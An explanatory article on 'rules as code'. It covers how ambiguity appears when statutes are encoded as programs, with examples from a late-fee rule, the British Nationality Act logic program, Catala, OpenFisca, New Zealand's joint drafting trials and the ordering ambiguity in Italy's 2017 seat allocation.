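# Machine-executable law and the ambiguities exposed when rules are written as code

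## What does it mean to write law as code, and where does ambiguity come in?

Rules as code means writing a version of laws, regulations or policies that a computer can execute. Much law already runs on computers. Tax offices, employers and accounting firms each read the same statute and write their own software to work out what people owe. Mohun and Roberts (2020), in *Cracking the Code*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposed that governments do this translation once, producing an official version for machines alongside the prose, and that they start while the rule is still in draft. They hoped this would make decisions faster and more consistent, and narrow the gap between what policymakers intend and what offices do. They also listed unsolved problems, including the legal status of the code and how to find and correct its errors.

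Several governments have since tried the idea, and the OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) introduced a narrower term, law as code, for executable versions of law in force that the state authorises and shares as public infrastructure. Engineers who build automated vehicles (vehicles that software drives for all or part of a trip) do related work, because the software needs traffic law in a form it can check while the vehicle moves. Both fields require encoding, which means translating a legal text into a program or a logical formula. The authoritative text is whichever version, prose or code, is binding if the two disagree.

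### From a scanned page to a program

A statute on a computer can be digitised, machine-readable or machine-executable. Digitised law, such as a scan or a PDF on a government website, can be read on a screen, but the file holds only an image or a string of letters. Machine-readable law adds tags that mark which words are a section number, a definition, a date or a cross-reference. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) recounts how one widely known tagging scheme, Akoma Ntoso, grew out of a United Nations project to strengthen the information systems of African parliaments. Tags let a computer find section 12 or list every defined term, but they don't let it work out whether someone owes a fee. That requires machine-executable law, which is a program that takes in the facts of a case and returns an answer.

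Writers on the subject do not consistently distinguish "machine-readable" from "machine-consumable". Ma and Wilson treat the two as synonyms, while Mohun and Roberts use "machine-consumable" for rules that computers can act on. An announcement of machine-readable law may therefore refer to tagged text or to a working program. The difference matters because tagging a sentence seldom requires anyone to decide what it means.

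### A one-line law

An invented provision might read, "A fee is due if payment arrives more than 30 days after notice." It seems well suited to a computer, and a programmer could encode it in one line.

```
fee_due = (payment_date - notice_date) > 30
```

The line runs, but it depends on decisions that the provision does not contain. If the office posts a letter on 1 March and it reaches the customer on 3 March, notice might count from posting, from delivery, or from the day the customer opens the envelope, though few offices could find that out. The 30 days might or might not include the day of notice. Subtracting one date from another leaves the first day out, so the code excludes the day of notice even if the programmer never considered the question. If 2 April is a public holiday, when banks are closed, a deadline that falls on it might stay there or move to the next day.

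| Notice counts from | Is that day included in the 30? | Last day to pay without a fee |
|---|---|---|
| Posting, 1 March | Yes | 30 March |
| Posting, 1 March | No | 31 March |
| Delivery, 3 March | Yes | 1 April |
| Delivery, 3 March | No | 2 April, or 3 April if holidays extend the deadline |

Three yes-or-no decisions give eight possible programs and, on these dates, five different deadlines. Four of the eight programs charge the fee to a customer whose money arrives on 1 April. If the system stores clock times as well as dates, a payment at 10 a.m. on the thirtieth day after a 9 a.m. notice comes 30 days and one hour after the notice. The program then adds a fee that few readers of the sentence would expect.

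Each of these decisions is an interpretive choice, stated or unstated, about which reading of a text the code will follow. Many countries have general statutes on how to count days, and a careful coder would look there first, but only after noticing the question. A lawyer with a single client can often ignore it, because if the client paid in February or in June, every reading gives the same result. *Representing Law as Code*, Suffolk LIT Lab's teaching page for people who build legal software, contrasts lawyers, who learn to apply law to facts, with coders, who have to apply a law to all possible sets of facts at once.

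Real statutes about time have the same problem. In *When logic lays down the law*, Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues (2018) studied the European Union regulation on how long truck and bus drivers may drive before they rest. Software enforces the regulation using recordings from a device in the cab. The regulation defines a week as running from Monday at 00:00 to Sunday at 24:00, but some of its provisions seem to need the ordinary sense of a week as any 168 consecutive hours. For example, an event that runs from 23:30 every Sunday until 00:30 on Monday is weekly in the ordinary sense, even though it doesn't fall within any single week as the regulation defines it. The regulation also requires drivers to make up for a shortened weekly rest before the end of the third week after it, but sets no earliest date, so as worded, extra rest taken three years earlier would count. Jespersen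 and colleagues concluded that programmers, not legislators, were deciding what was legally correct. Several of them worked on a project with a company that sells legal software to the transport sector, which gives them an interest in finding such faults, but anyone can check their examples against the regulation's text.

### What a text can leave open

The problem in the late-fee sentence is mostly ambiguity, which means that a text has two or more distinct readings that can give different results. "Thirty days after notice" either includes the first day or excludes it, and choosing one reading settles the question. A vague word, by contrast, has no sharp boundary. If the fee were due when payment did not arrive "within a reasonable time", no list of two or three readings would cover the possibilities. Drafters often want vagueness. According to the law review article *Logic and Laws*, words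 such as "reasonable", "undue" and "good faith" let a tribunal temper rules that would otherwise be harsh, but they are also a common source of litigation.

In law, open texture means that the wording of a general rule leaves some cases undecided. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945 for the possibility that a word will turn out to be vague, and the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied it to legal rules. The standard example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He answered that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Deduction from the rule cannot settle these cases, so somebody has to decide them and take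 responsibility for the decision.

Hart's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), argues that better drafting would not cure this. It rejects, even as an ideal, a rule so detailed that it settles every case beforehand. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aim is incomplete. Those who banned vehicles had chosen quiet over cars, but they had not weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, since nobody had thought of one. Fixing the meaning of "vehicle" at the outset settles such cases "in advance, but also in the dark". A coder does this by defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, which bans the toy car and the electric wheelchair but allows the horse-drawn carriage.

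On Hart's account, a coder can safely decide at least the core cases from the word alone. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller disagreed. His example, which Schauer (2008) discusses in *Vehicles in the Park*, was a military truck in perfect working order that stands in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller held that nobody could know whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. If Fuller was right, a program that decides from the word alone can go wrong even on easy cases, though such errors are presumably rare.

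Discretion is power given to an official to choose among several lawful outcomes, and it does not depend on unclear wording. Under section 3(4) of the British Nationality Act 1981, the Secretary of State may, "in the special circumstances of a particular case", treat a limit of twelve months as if it were six years. The minister has a choice even though the numbers are exact. Enforcement discretion is the freedom of police and prosecutors not to act on a violation they could punish, as when an officer lets a driver slightly over the speed limit pass. The wording of the speed limit does not mention this freedom, so someone who encodes the limit faithfully will leave it out.

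### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can decide how much to leave open. A rule, in the narrow sense that lawyers contrast with a standard, is fixed in advance, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the judgement to each case. *The Concept of Law* describes the choice between them as a compromise that every legal system makes between the need for rules that people can apply to themselves without asking an official and the need to leave open issues that make sense only when a concrete case has raised them.

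Hart's main example of a standard is the duty of due care in accident law. Due care usually includes stopping, looking and listening where one expects traffic, which is a very small burden unless the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. No legislature could list all such circumstances beforehand. Under a standard, however, a driver may learn what was required only afterwards, from a court. Fixed rules work better where few circumstances would change anyone's mind, as with killing, or where it matters mainly that everybody does the same thing, as with which side of the road to drive on. As a middle course, the legislature can set a standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and an agency can then write detailed rules for each industry.

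A rule is fairly easy to write as code, although the late-fee sentence shows that it can still be difficult. A standard is harder because it requires judgement. Either the program stops so that a person can make the judgement, or the coder replaces the judgement with a number, which turns the standard into a rule.

### Two early encodings

The idea that formal language could expose such problems dates back to at least the 1950s. In *Symbolic Logic*, Allen (1957), then a research fellow at Yale Law School, proposed that lawyers draft statutes and contracts with six logical connectives: "if … then", "if and only if", "and", "not", "or" meaning "one or the other but not both", and "or" meaning "one or the other or both". He kept the ordinary English but changed the layout, putting each condition on a numbered line and the legal consequence underneath. A single or double ruled line between them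 showed whether meeting the conditions was one way to reach the consequence or the only way.

Allen tried this on section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, an American model law. If the goods have not reached the buyer (call this A), and the buyer has repudiated the contract, shown an inability to perform it or seriously breached it (B), the seller may cancel (F) by giving notice (E). The section does not settle whether notice is one way to cancel or the only way. On the first view it means

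$$(A \land B \land E) \rightarrow F,$$

so that A, B and E together are enough for F. On the second it means

$$(A \land B) \rightarrow (E \leftrightarrow F),$$

so that, once A and B hold, the seller may cancel if and only if there is notice. The same doubt affects A and B. With two possibilities for each of three conditions there are $2^3 = 8$ readings, and Allen wrote out all eight before settling on the first as the most reasonable in the light of neighbouring sections. Elsewhere in the article Allen merged parts of two sections of the American tax code into one statement and ran through all 32 combinations of five facts to show that the new version gave the same answers as the old. A programmer would recognise this as a test suite.

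Allen wanted to use logic to remove the gaps in law that come from inept drafting. He accepted that some generality is necessary, and that courts will and should go on filling the gaps it leaves. A drafter who wanted to leave a question open could still write a plain "or", but would now do so deliberately. Ma and Wilson object that Allen too readily treats uncertainty in sentence structure as accidental, and so reduces the difficulties of drafting to a problem that symbols can fix. That is a fair warning about the method's ambitions, but it applies less to the 1957 article than they suggest, because Allen allowed for structural ambiguity that a legislature wants.

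Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) moved from layout to software in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. The group, at Imperial College London, wanted to find out whether Prolog, a programming language built on logic, could express and apply legislation. They chose the 1981 Act partly because it was controversial and they hoped that formal definitions might help clarify the controversy. The Act was also convenient because it was fairly self-contained and, when they began in 1983, no court decisions complicated it. Their rules have the form "A if B and C and so on". A simplified version of the first rule looks like this.

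```
X is a citizen if
    X's birthplace is the UK, and
    X's birth date D is 1 January 1983 or later, and
    some parent of X is a citizen on date D
```

To answer a question about Peter, the program works backwards from the conclusion to its conditions, looks for rules or facts that establish each one, and prompts the user for any missing information. On request, it displays the chain of rules behind its answer. The full encoding contained about 500 rules.

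The group handled vague conditions by leaving them in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They encoded the minister's power in section 3(4) as a second rule with an extra condition, that the Secretary of State has decided to apply it. Foundlings were harder to encode. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. But Prolog ordinarily treats a statement as false when it cannot prove it. When both parents were unknown, it could not prove that either one qualified, so the obvious encoding treated both as unqualified and withheld citizenship, contrary to the Act. The group got round this by having the user supply the negative facts. They also found that the Act has no provision for cases where the parents later turn up and neither qualifies, which removes the grounds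 for the child's citizenship.

Home Office officials who had helped to draft the Act saw the program in January 1984 and remarked that such a tool could help with drafting. Sergot and colleagues, like Allen, hoped that lawmakers would use formal versions to remove unintended ambiguity and to test rules before they came into force. Yet they found less ambiguity than they had expected, and wrote that the intended reading was usually easy to identify. They may have missed some ambiguities, because a coder who finds one reading obvious can overlook others. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated the Act over two summer months without expert legal help. The group ran only a limited number of test cases, and the program left out portions of the Act, including decisions at the minister's discretion.

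For example, the Act does not say on what date a foundling becomes British. The group's program used the day the child was found, although the group conceded that the wording pointed to the day of birth. The group recorded this choice in the article, but a person using the program would have seen only a date. Does encoding reveal such choices, or does it only force somebody to make them? Should the legislature, an agency, a court or the programmer make them?

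## Which governments publish rules as code, and what legal force does the code have?

The program for the British Nationality Act was a research exercise, but governments have since encoded tax, benefit and employment rules themselves. The public uses French benefit simulators every day. Most of the other government projects have produced prototypes, drafting advice or plans. As far as their published descriptions show, none of these projects has made code the authoritative text.

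The programmes differ mainly in when the coding happens. Some teams encode law that is already in force. A team in New Zealand drafted prose and code together, so it could still change the prose if it found a problem in the code. Jersey's drafting office marked up the structure of legal provisions, but the markup is not executable.

### Encoding law already in force

OpenFisca is a free, open-source platform for writing tax and benefit rules as code. According to Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code*, the French government developed it in 2011, at first to predict the effects of policy changes. Mes Aides, a website that estimated which benefits a person could claim, later used the same rules. A government institution now encodes the main national benefits, and local ones have been added gradually. Developers were still updating the French rules in April 2026, when code.gouv.fr's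 *openfisca/openfisca-france* listed 144 unresolved error reports and requests.

Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site, lists other uses of OpenFisca, including a benefits portal run by the agricultural social insurance fund, economists' studies of reforms, and a version of Mes Aides for Barcelona. LexImpact, a team inside the French National Assembly, uses OpenFisca to let members simulate changes to taxes and benefits. The team officially joined the Assembly in 2020, according to ModParl's *From Paris*.

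The best evidence of public use comes from a related simulator, Aides Jeunes. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation reported that the simulator covered more than 700 forms of aid and directed 80,000 people a month. Its makers wanted to reach people who were missing out on aid they could claim. The monthly figure does not show how many of these people received aid or how often the estimates were right. The simulator gives only an estimate, and people still have to apply to get a decision.

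Australia's federal government has also built on OpenFisca. *Rules as Code (RaC)*, a page from the government's website platform, GovCMS, describes 16 prototypes that 13 agencies helped build over 18 months in 2024 and 2025. The teams rewrote the rules in plain English, turned them into questions for the user, and then wrote code. This adds a translation step that could change the rules' meaning. GovCMS now offers the tools to any agency on its platform and says the work has moved into production, but does not say how many services are live. It lists benefits such as consistent decisions and shorter forms, but gives no measurements. It also promises people "the same authoritative answer" wherever they ask, but does not explain what happens if that answer conflicts with the statute, or how to encode a provision that needs judgement.

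Mohun and Roberts describe a much narrower Canadian pilot from 2020, in which lawyers, drafters and developers spent eight weeks encoding the federal rules on vacation pay. They chose these rules because they were prescriptive. The team turned the regulations into a series of yes-or-no questions and built a simple prototype. While doing this, they noticed that the regulations did not cover how medical leave affects vacation pay, which an employer needs to know to calculate the amount. The prototype never served the public, so the pilot could not show whether encoding improves a service.

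### How Catala handles exceptions

Catala, a programming language from the French computer science institute Inria, is meant for software that calculates the tax people actually owe. Such software has to cover every case, whereas a benefit simulator can be useful even if it simplifies the law. Catala code sits directly beneath the paragraph of law it encodes, and a lawyer and a programmer are supposed to write it together.

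*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) encodes parts of section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which lets people sell their home without paying tax on some of the profit. Under the general rule in paragraph (a), the seller must have owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the five years before the sale. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the tax-free profit at $250,000, and (b)(2)(A) raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples who file a joint return. A later paragraph denies the whole tax break to anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years.

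Statutes are often written like this, with the general case first and the exceptions scattered after it. Programmers tend to test the most specific case first, so they have to reorder the statute, which makes it hard to match a line of code to a paragraph of law. Catala lets the code keep the statute's order. Slightly simplified, the two caps look like this.

```
[Text of paragraph (b)(1)]

    definition gain_cap equals $250,000

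[Text of paragraph (b)(2)(A)]

    exception
    definition gain_cap under condition
      paragraph_A_applies
    consequence equals $500,000
```

Both definitions apply to a couple who meet the conditions, but the word "exception" gives the second one priority. A couple with a profit of $400,000 therefore pays no tax on it, while a single seller with the same profit pays tax on $150,000. Without that word, the program would have stopped with an error on the couple's case, because both definitions would have applied and neither would have had priority.

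The $250,000 cap is a defeasible rule, which means that it holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. Catala handles such rules with a form of default logic, which logicians developed for reasoning from general cases that have exceptions. The compiler, which translates Catala into ordinary programming languages such as Python, first turns each definition into an expression of the form

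$$\langle e_1, \ldots, e_n \mid j :\!- c \rangle.$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the exceptions, $j$ is the condition for the general rule, and $c$ is the general rule's result. The computer looks at the exceptions first. If exactly one of them gives a value, that value is the answer, and if two or more do, the program stops. If none does, the answer is $c$ when $j$ is true, and there is no answer when $j$ is false. If $A$ stands for the conditions in paragraph (b)(2)(A), the cap in dollars is

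$$\langle \langle\; \mid A :\!- 500{,}000 \rangle \mid \text{true} :\!- 250{,}000 \rangle.$$

Exceptions can have exceptions of their own, which Merigoux and colleagues found in real statutes, though rarely.

The error shows when a coder forgot to rank two rules or the statute failed to rank them, but not when a coder ranked them wrongly. Merigoux and colleagues also used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the compiler's core steps preserve the meaning of the Catala code. This is a strong guarantee about the compiler, but Catala still depends on the lawyer to ensure that the code means what the statute means. There is limited evidence that lawyers can read the code. COHUBICOL's *Catala*, a review from a research project on computational law, found good results in a test with 18 law students but called the test non-rigorous.

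Catala's designers intended it for law that seldom calls for human judgement, such as taxes, family benefits and pensions. The introductory guide to Catala urges caution about automating anything beyond tax and social benefits. Within those fields, it recommends covering every case, because a service that automates only the simple ones can confuse both claimants and caseworkers.

The published Catala code covers housing benefits, family allowances, inheritance law and income tax, at least in part. Complete coverage takes a lot of work. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) estimates that each section of tax law takes hours to encode, and the French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages. By contrast, *Rules as Code for a More Transparent and Efficient Global Economy* (Rapson, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2025) told the G7 governments that rules as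 code needs "minimal upfront investment", but its abstract gives no figures to support this. The claim may be true of a small eligibility checker, but it's hard to believe of a whole tax code unless AI does much of the translation.

French agencies have tested Catala, but published sources do not show that they have put it into daily use. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, one with the national family benefits fund and one with the tax administration. The software notes in OCaml's *package catala* still describe Catala as a research project with an unstable compiler.

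### Drafting prose and code together

If a coder finds a gap in an Act, fixing it requires another Act. New Zealand's Service Innovation Lab wanted to find such problems earlier. In 2018 it brought tax officials, a policy analyst, legislative drafters and a software developer together for three weeks. The New Zealand Government's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018) describes how they redrafted parts of two Acts. The Rates Rebate Act gives low-income home owners up to $620 a year towards their rates, a local property tax, and the Holidays Act guarantees employees four weeks of paid leave a year.

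The team began by diagramming a concept model, which showed how terms such as "ratepayer" and "application" were related, and a decision model, which listed the questions to answer and the facts each answer required. The people working on rates rebates then used these models to write legislative prose, pseudocode (structured English that programmers use to plan software) and Python code side by side. Those working on holidays did the same, but the government did not publish their drafts because they were based on a speculative redesign of annual leave.

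The eligibility test was easy to encode. A person qualifies if they are a ratepayer, the property is residential, and it is their usual place of residence, so the code joins three conditions with "and". Usual residence is a yes-or-no input, so somebody still has to decide where a person with two homes usually lives.

The calculation went less well. The prose, which has no brackets, gives the subsidy as income minus a base rate of $15,000, divided by the number of dependants, times 10%, times the rates payable. The code puts the subtraction in brackets and divides the result by the product of the other three quantities. For a household with an income of $25,000, two dependants and rates of $2,000, the two formulas give very different results.

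| Version | Calculation | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, in the usual mathematical order | 25,000 − (15,000 ÷ 2 × 0.1 × 2,000) | −$1,475,000 |
| Prose, if the reader subtracts first | (25,000 − 15,000) ÷ 2 × 0.1 × 2,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Python code | (25,000 − 15,000) ÷ (2 × 0.1 × 2,000) | $25 |

The absurd amounts don't much matter, since the formula was a simplified version of the real one. The disagreement between the versions is important because the New Zealand Government credited joint drafting with keeping them aligned and eliminating translation errors. The code also counts a household with no dependants as having one, to avoid dividing by zero, a rule missing from the prose. Such differences are easier to spot with the versions side by side, but somebody has to test them on a few households.

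The team favoured encoding calculations, factual tests of eligibility and procedures that people repeat, such as the 14 steps for certifying raw milk. It saw no value in encoding a provision that takes effect once, such as one that creates a public body. Where a provision needed judgement, the team advised drafters to distinguish factual conditions, such as age, from legal ones, such as reasonableness. It also advised them to put uncertain conditions as late as possible in the sequence of questions, so that these do not hold up questions with definite answers.

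The team expected joint drafting to deliver policies faster, but could not show this in three weeks of work on two old Acts. It also had no time to test whether draft code would help people try out a policy before it became law. The lab later ran a six-week, part-time experiment on accident compensation, described in Service Innovation Lab's *ACC Better Rules Collaboration* (2019). According to Service Innovation Lab's *Legislation as Code*, it also worked on public services that help people check whether they qualify for a rates rebate or for financial help with a new baby. These services applied existing law. When Mohun and Roberts surveyed the field in 2020, they found that few governments had tried drafting prose and code together, though several planned to.

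### Marking up the structure

Legislative drafters in Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, set up a more modest two-year project to run until the end of 2024. The Jersey Legislative Drafting Office's *Computer-Readable Legislation Project (CRLP)* includes a diagram of the if-then structure of a provision and another that labels the parts of a criminal offence. The office counts this work as rules as code, although the result is tagged text, not a program.

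The advantage is that words needing judgement stay as they are. A drafter can label "without reasonable excuse" as an exception without deciding which excuses are reasonable. But labelling may still require an interpretive choice. A drafter who tagged the section that Allen could read in eight ways, for example, would have had to pick one reading. The drafter is at least well placed to choose, and can reword the provision if the choice is difficult.

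### Changing how governments draft

Some governments have changed how they write law before turning it into code. Since 2018 a Danish secretariat has checked bills against seven principles for "digital-ready" legislation, which include clear rules, uniform concepts across authorities and the possibility of automated processing. Mohun and Roberts report that drafters have to consider whether they could use objective criteria, and the Danish guidance warns that vague terms and numerous exceptions can hinder efficient digital administration. This approach removes some judgement from the law, so a caseworker who could once take account of a family's unusual circumstances may have to decide by age or income alone.

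Estonia proposed a milder duty in 2026. An amendment to its drafting rules would require officials who begin work on a law to assess whether automation or AI could be part of the solution. They could conclude that neither could, and they would not have to write any code. Lehtmets (2026), in *Estonia Is Making AI Feasibility Assessment Mandatory in Its Legislative Process*, reported in March that the amendment was out for public consultation, with a proposed start date of 1 May. The government admitted in its memorandum that the duty would add to officials' workload and that its effects were hard to predict.

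German bodies published two papers in 2019, one on creating machine-consumable law and the other on designing a law's content before its wording. Mohun and Roberts class both as strategy rather than as projects that produce working code. Austria's Federal Chancellery has run a project since 2022 to lay the foundations for encoding laws with logic programming, the approach used in the British Nationality Act program. The OECD policy database entry *Law as Code* (2025) lists the project as active but mentions no law it has encoded and no service that uses the results.

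Because OpenFisca, Catala and logic programming are all in use, one country's code may be of little help to another. A multi-year European action plan tries to address this through shared standards and joint experiments. Its backers presented it to 250 participants at a congress in March 2026, according to Digital Government's *Presentation of Rules as Code action plan* (2026), a Dutch government page. The plan does not give any code legal force.

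### What legal force the code has

The New Zealand team hoped people could rely equally on the prose and the code. It left open what the state should enact or publish as authoritative: the prose alone, the prose with the diagrams, or the prose with the code. Two years later Mohun and Roberts asked whether a government would be liable if a business followed official code that was wrong, but they had no answer. They also reported an objection from McIntyre, who feared that encoded legislation would replace the evolving values of judges with those of programmers. They replied that people could at least inspect an official version, unlike most of the software that agencies and businesses already use.

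The reply is right about current practice, but official code would carry more weight than a firm's private software. COHUBICOL points out that the people who write Catala code usually have no legal authority to settle what a rule means, and that a later court ruling can make their code out of date. Someone would have to track court rulings as well as new legislation and update the code accordingly.

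The OECD's consultation of July 2026 proposes that the legal text remain binding. The code would keep explicit links to that text but would not change the law, affect its interpretation or decide individual cases. The OECD also wants discretionary and evaluative elements to "remain visible as such", so that a coder does not turn them into fixed rules without anyone noticing. It predicts significant gains in efficiency and trust but offers no measurements of them. Its proposals do not bind any government.

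Code can have great practical force without any legal force. In 2021 France still calculated income tax with a system designed in 1990, with about 80,000 lines in an in-house language that only a handful of experts could audit. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2021), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, had to reverse-engineer the system to build a replacement for its ageing tools, and the tax administration then began to adopt the replacement. A taxpayer could dispute the result by citing the statute, but would first have to suspect that the program had departed from it.

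Publishing the code would make such errors easier to find, but the interpretive choices would remain. Lorenzo and colleagues note that a programmer using Catala must commit to a single interpretation of each provision. If many agencies and businesses use the same official code, they will all apply that interpretation, even though it has no legal effect on what the text means. Code can fairly easily show where a condition needs judgement, as the 1986 program did with its conditional answers. Ambiguous phrases are harder to show, because the reading the coder rejected is lost unless the coder wrote it down.

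## What kinds of ambiguity appear when a legal text is executed?

A coder can write down a rejected reading only after noticing that the text allows more than one. Some ambiguities are obvious, such as the vague term "good character" or a choice that an Act expressly gives to a minister. Others become apparent only when someone writes a provision as a series of steps and works through a case.

| Kind | Example | What the text leaves open | When it usually shows |
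|---|---|---|---|
| Vague term | "Good character", British Nationality Act | Where the term stops applying | On reading |
| Grant of discretion | Section 3(4) of the same Act | What the minister will decide | On reading |
| Grouping of "and", "or" and exceptions | Section 65, Uniform Sales Act | Which conditions belong together | On careful reading |
| Conflicting or circular provisions | Section 99K(2), Australia's National Health Act; Article 85, Italy's electoral law | Which words prevail, or where to stop | Conflicts on reading, circles on execution |
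| Order of operations | Article 83, Italy's electoral law | Which step comes first | On execution |
| Missing case | Article 83 again | What to do when no rule applies | On execution |
| Rounding and dates | Section 121, US Internal Revenue Code | Which day is two years after 29 February | On execution |

### What a careful reader can find

Vague terms and grants of discretion are easy to spot as sources of ambiguity. So are traffic rules that require a safe distance, but these must be applied while the vehicle is moving, when there is no time for a person to interpret the wording.

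Ambiguity in how conditions are grouped takes more care. Allen found eight readings of one section of the Uniform Sales Act, and he and a colleague later counted 48 in a two-sentence provision. Lawyers look for such readings when a client stands to gain from one, but coders can miss them because the programming language groups the conditions by its own rules. Most languages evaluate "and" before "or", so the condition `resident or citizen and adult` admits a child who is a resident.

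Some contradictions are also visible in the text itself. Section 99K(2) of Australia's National Health Act 1953 says an authority "must comply with the relevant guidelines" set by the minister. "Must comply" suggests a binding rule, but "guidelines" suggests advice to weigh. The wording led to litigation in *Smoker v Pharmacy Restructuring Authority*.

A contradiction is harder to find when it is spread over several documents. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) describes a case from New South Wales, where the law on counting votes did not settle which transfer of votes was the "last" one when several candidates won at the same count. In the official software specification, the prose contradicted the pseudocode. The certified program followed the defective version and changed the result of a council election. Someone who read only the statute would have seen that "last" was ambiguous,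 but not how the software interpreted it.

### How Italy distributes its seats

Crafa (2024), in *Algorithmic Thinking for the Legal Writing*, found that one paragraph of Italy's 2017 electoral law allows several procedures because it doesn't state the order of steps. These procedures can elect different people from the same votes. Coppola then ran them on the September 2022 votes for the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

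Parliament has since replaced this system, which mixed single-member districts with proportional seats. A law approved on 8 October 2026 makes the system proportional and gives the winning alliance bonus seats if it reaches 42% of the vote (Zampano, 2026, *Italy's parliament gives final approval to Meloni's electoral reform*). The president signed it the next day (Sky TG24, 2026, *Mattarella ha promulgato la legge elettorale*).

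In 2022 the Chamber had 400 members. Districts elected 147 of them, Italians overseas elected 8, and the other 245 held proportional seats in 27 constituencies. Parties could run alone or in coalitions, and for the first division of seats the law treated a coalition as a single competitor. "Bloc" here means either a coalition or a party running alone. Article 83 set out the following steps for the national electoral office.

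1. Divide the 245 seats among the blocs that passed the thresholds, in proportion to their national votes. In 2022 the centre-right was entitled to 114, the centre-left to 68, the Five Star Movement to 41, Azione–Italia Viva to 21 and a linguistic-minority list to 1.
2. In each constituency, divide the blocs' combined votes by the number of seats there and drop any fraction. The result, called the quotient, is roughly the number of votes needed for one seat.
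3. Divide each bloc's votes in the constituency by the quotient. The whole number in the answer is the number of seats the bloc receives at once.
4. Give the leftover seats to the blocs with the largest decimal parts.
5. Exclude from the leftover seats any bloc that has already received its national total.
6. Compare each bloc's seats across the country with its national total, and transfer seats from blocs with too many to blocs with too few.

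The word "already" makes the exclusion ambiguous. The office has to repeat steps 2 to 5 for every constituency, but Article 83 does not specify whether to finish one constituency before starting the next or complete each step in every constituency before moving to the next step. The order does not affect the quotients or the whole-number seats, which depend only on local votes. But the exclusion depends on how many seats a bloc has already won elsewhere, so its effect varies with when the office checks.

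### One clause, three readings

Crafa identified three procedures that fit the wording. Coppola calls them A, B and C.

```
Reading A
    for each constituency in turn:
        award the whole-number seats
        award the leftover seats, skipping any bloc now at its total

Reading B
    award the whole-number seats everywhere
    for each constituency in turn:
        award the leftover seats, skipping any bloc now at its total

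Reading C
    award the whole-number seats everywhere
    list the blocs that are now at their total
    award the leftover seats everywhere, skipping only the listed blocs
```

All three readings end with the comparison and transfers in step 6. Reading A is the most direct way to follow the article, which describes a constituency's calculation from start to finish. Reading B resembles a 1993 Italian law, which also fixed the order of the constituencies, from least to most populated. Parliamentary documents suggest that officials use Reading C, but Crafa could not confirm this because the interior ministry does not publish its counting manual.

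The readings diverge in Sardinia, which had seven proportional seats and a quotient of 89,075 votes. The whole numbers filled five seats and left two over.

| Bloc | Votes ÷ quotient | Whole-number seats | Seats under C, before transfers | Seats under A, before transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-right | 2.9611 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Centre-left | 2.0062 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Five Star Movement | 1.6781 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
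| Azione–Italia Viva | 0.3547 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under C, the leftover seats went to the blocs with the two largest decimal parts, 0.9611 and 0.6781. No bloc was excluded, because none had reached its national total on whole-number seats alone. Under A, Sardinia came second to last in the order that the official worksheets use. By then the Five Star Movement had 43 seats, above its national total of 41, because nothing caps the whole-number seats, and Azione–Italia Viva had reached its total of 21. Both were therefore excluded, and the second leftover seat went to the centre-left, which had a decimal part of 0.0062.

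That seat brought the centre-left to its total of 68, so it could not receive any of the leftover seats in Trentino-Alto Adige, the last constituency. A decimal part of 0.0124 beat one of 0.8562 there. Article 83 requires officials to prefer the largest decimal parts, but under A they would have done nearly the opposite in the last two constituencies.

### What the 2022 votes showed

With extensive help from AI coding assistants, Coppola wrote a program that works out the names of the elected deputies from the votes in each municipality. It covers 391 of the 400 seats, leaving out the overseas seats and the Aosta Valley, which had separate rules. Under C, its winner matched the official one in 389 of the 391 seats. Both exceptions are among four seats that the Chamber's elections committee put under investigation in July 2025. In one of them, the regional office's minutes give two inconsistent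 sets of percentages for the same lists.

The comparison also revealed three misreadings in Coppola's code. One concerned Article 83-bis, which divides a constituency's seats among smaller areas called colleges. The article bases its quotient on the votes of "all the lists", but the official figures fit only if the office counted just the lists that had passed the thresholds. For one party in Lombardy, the minutes recorded a decimal part of 0.3407. Coppola got 0.3398 by counting only the lists that had passed and 0.3048 by counting all of them.

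Correcting code after seeing the right names could make a program look better than it is, but Coppola used the minutes to decide each correction and did not change the part of the code that distinguishes A, B and C.

With the constituencies in their official order, four deputies won seats only under A and four others only under C. Umberto Bossi, the founder of the League, won a seat under C and lost it under A. Small errors in the open data do not explain the difference. The data differ from the certified national totals by at most 0.06%. When Coppola shifted the parties' votes by that much, all eight names still differed in each of 100 trials. With shifts five times as large, exactly the same differences appeared in 47 of 100 trials.

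The result of reading A also depends on the order of the constituencies. Reversing it replaced six deputies with six others. In 1,000 random orders, Coppola found 560 different outcomes, and 74 of the orders gave the same parliament as reading C. In a larger run of 15 million orders, the election of 140 people depended on the order. These counts measure how much the wording leaves to whoever chooses the order. They aren't probabilities, since a real office would presumably follow a conventional order.

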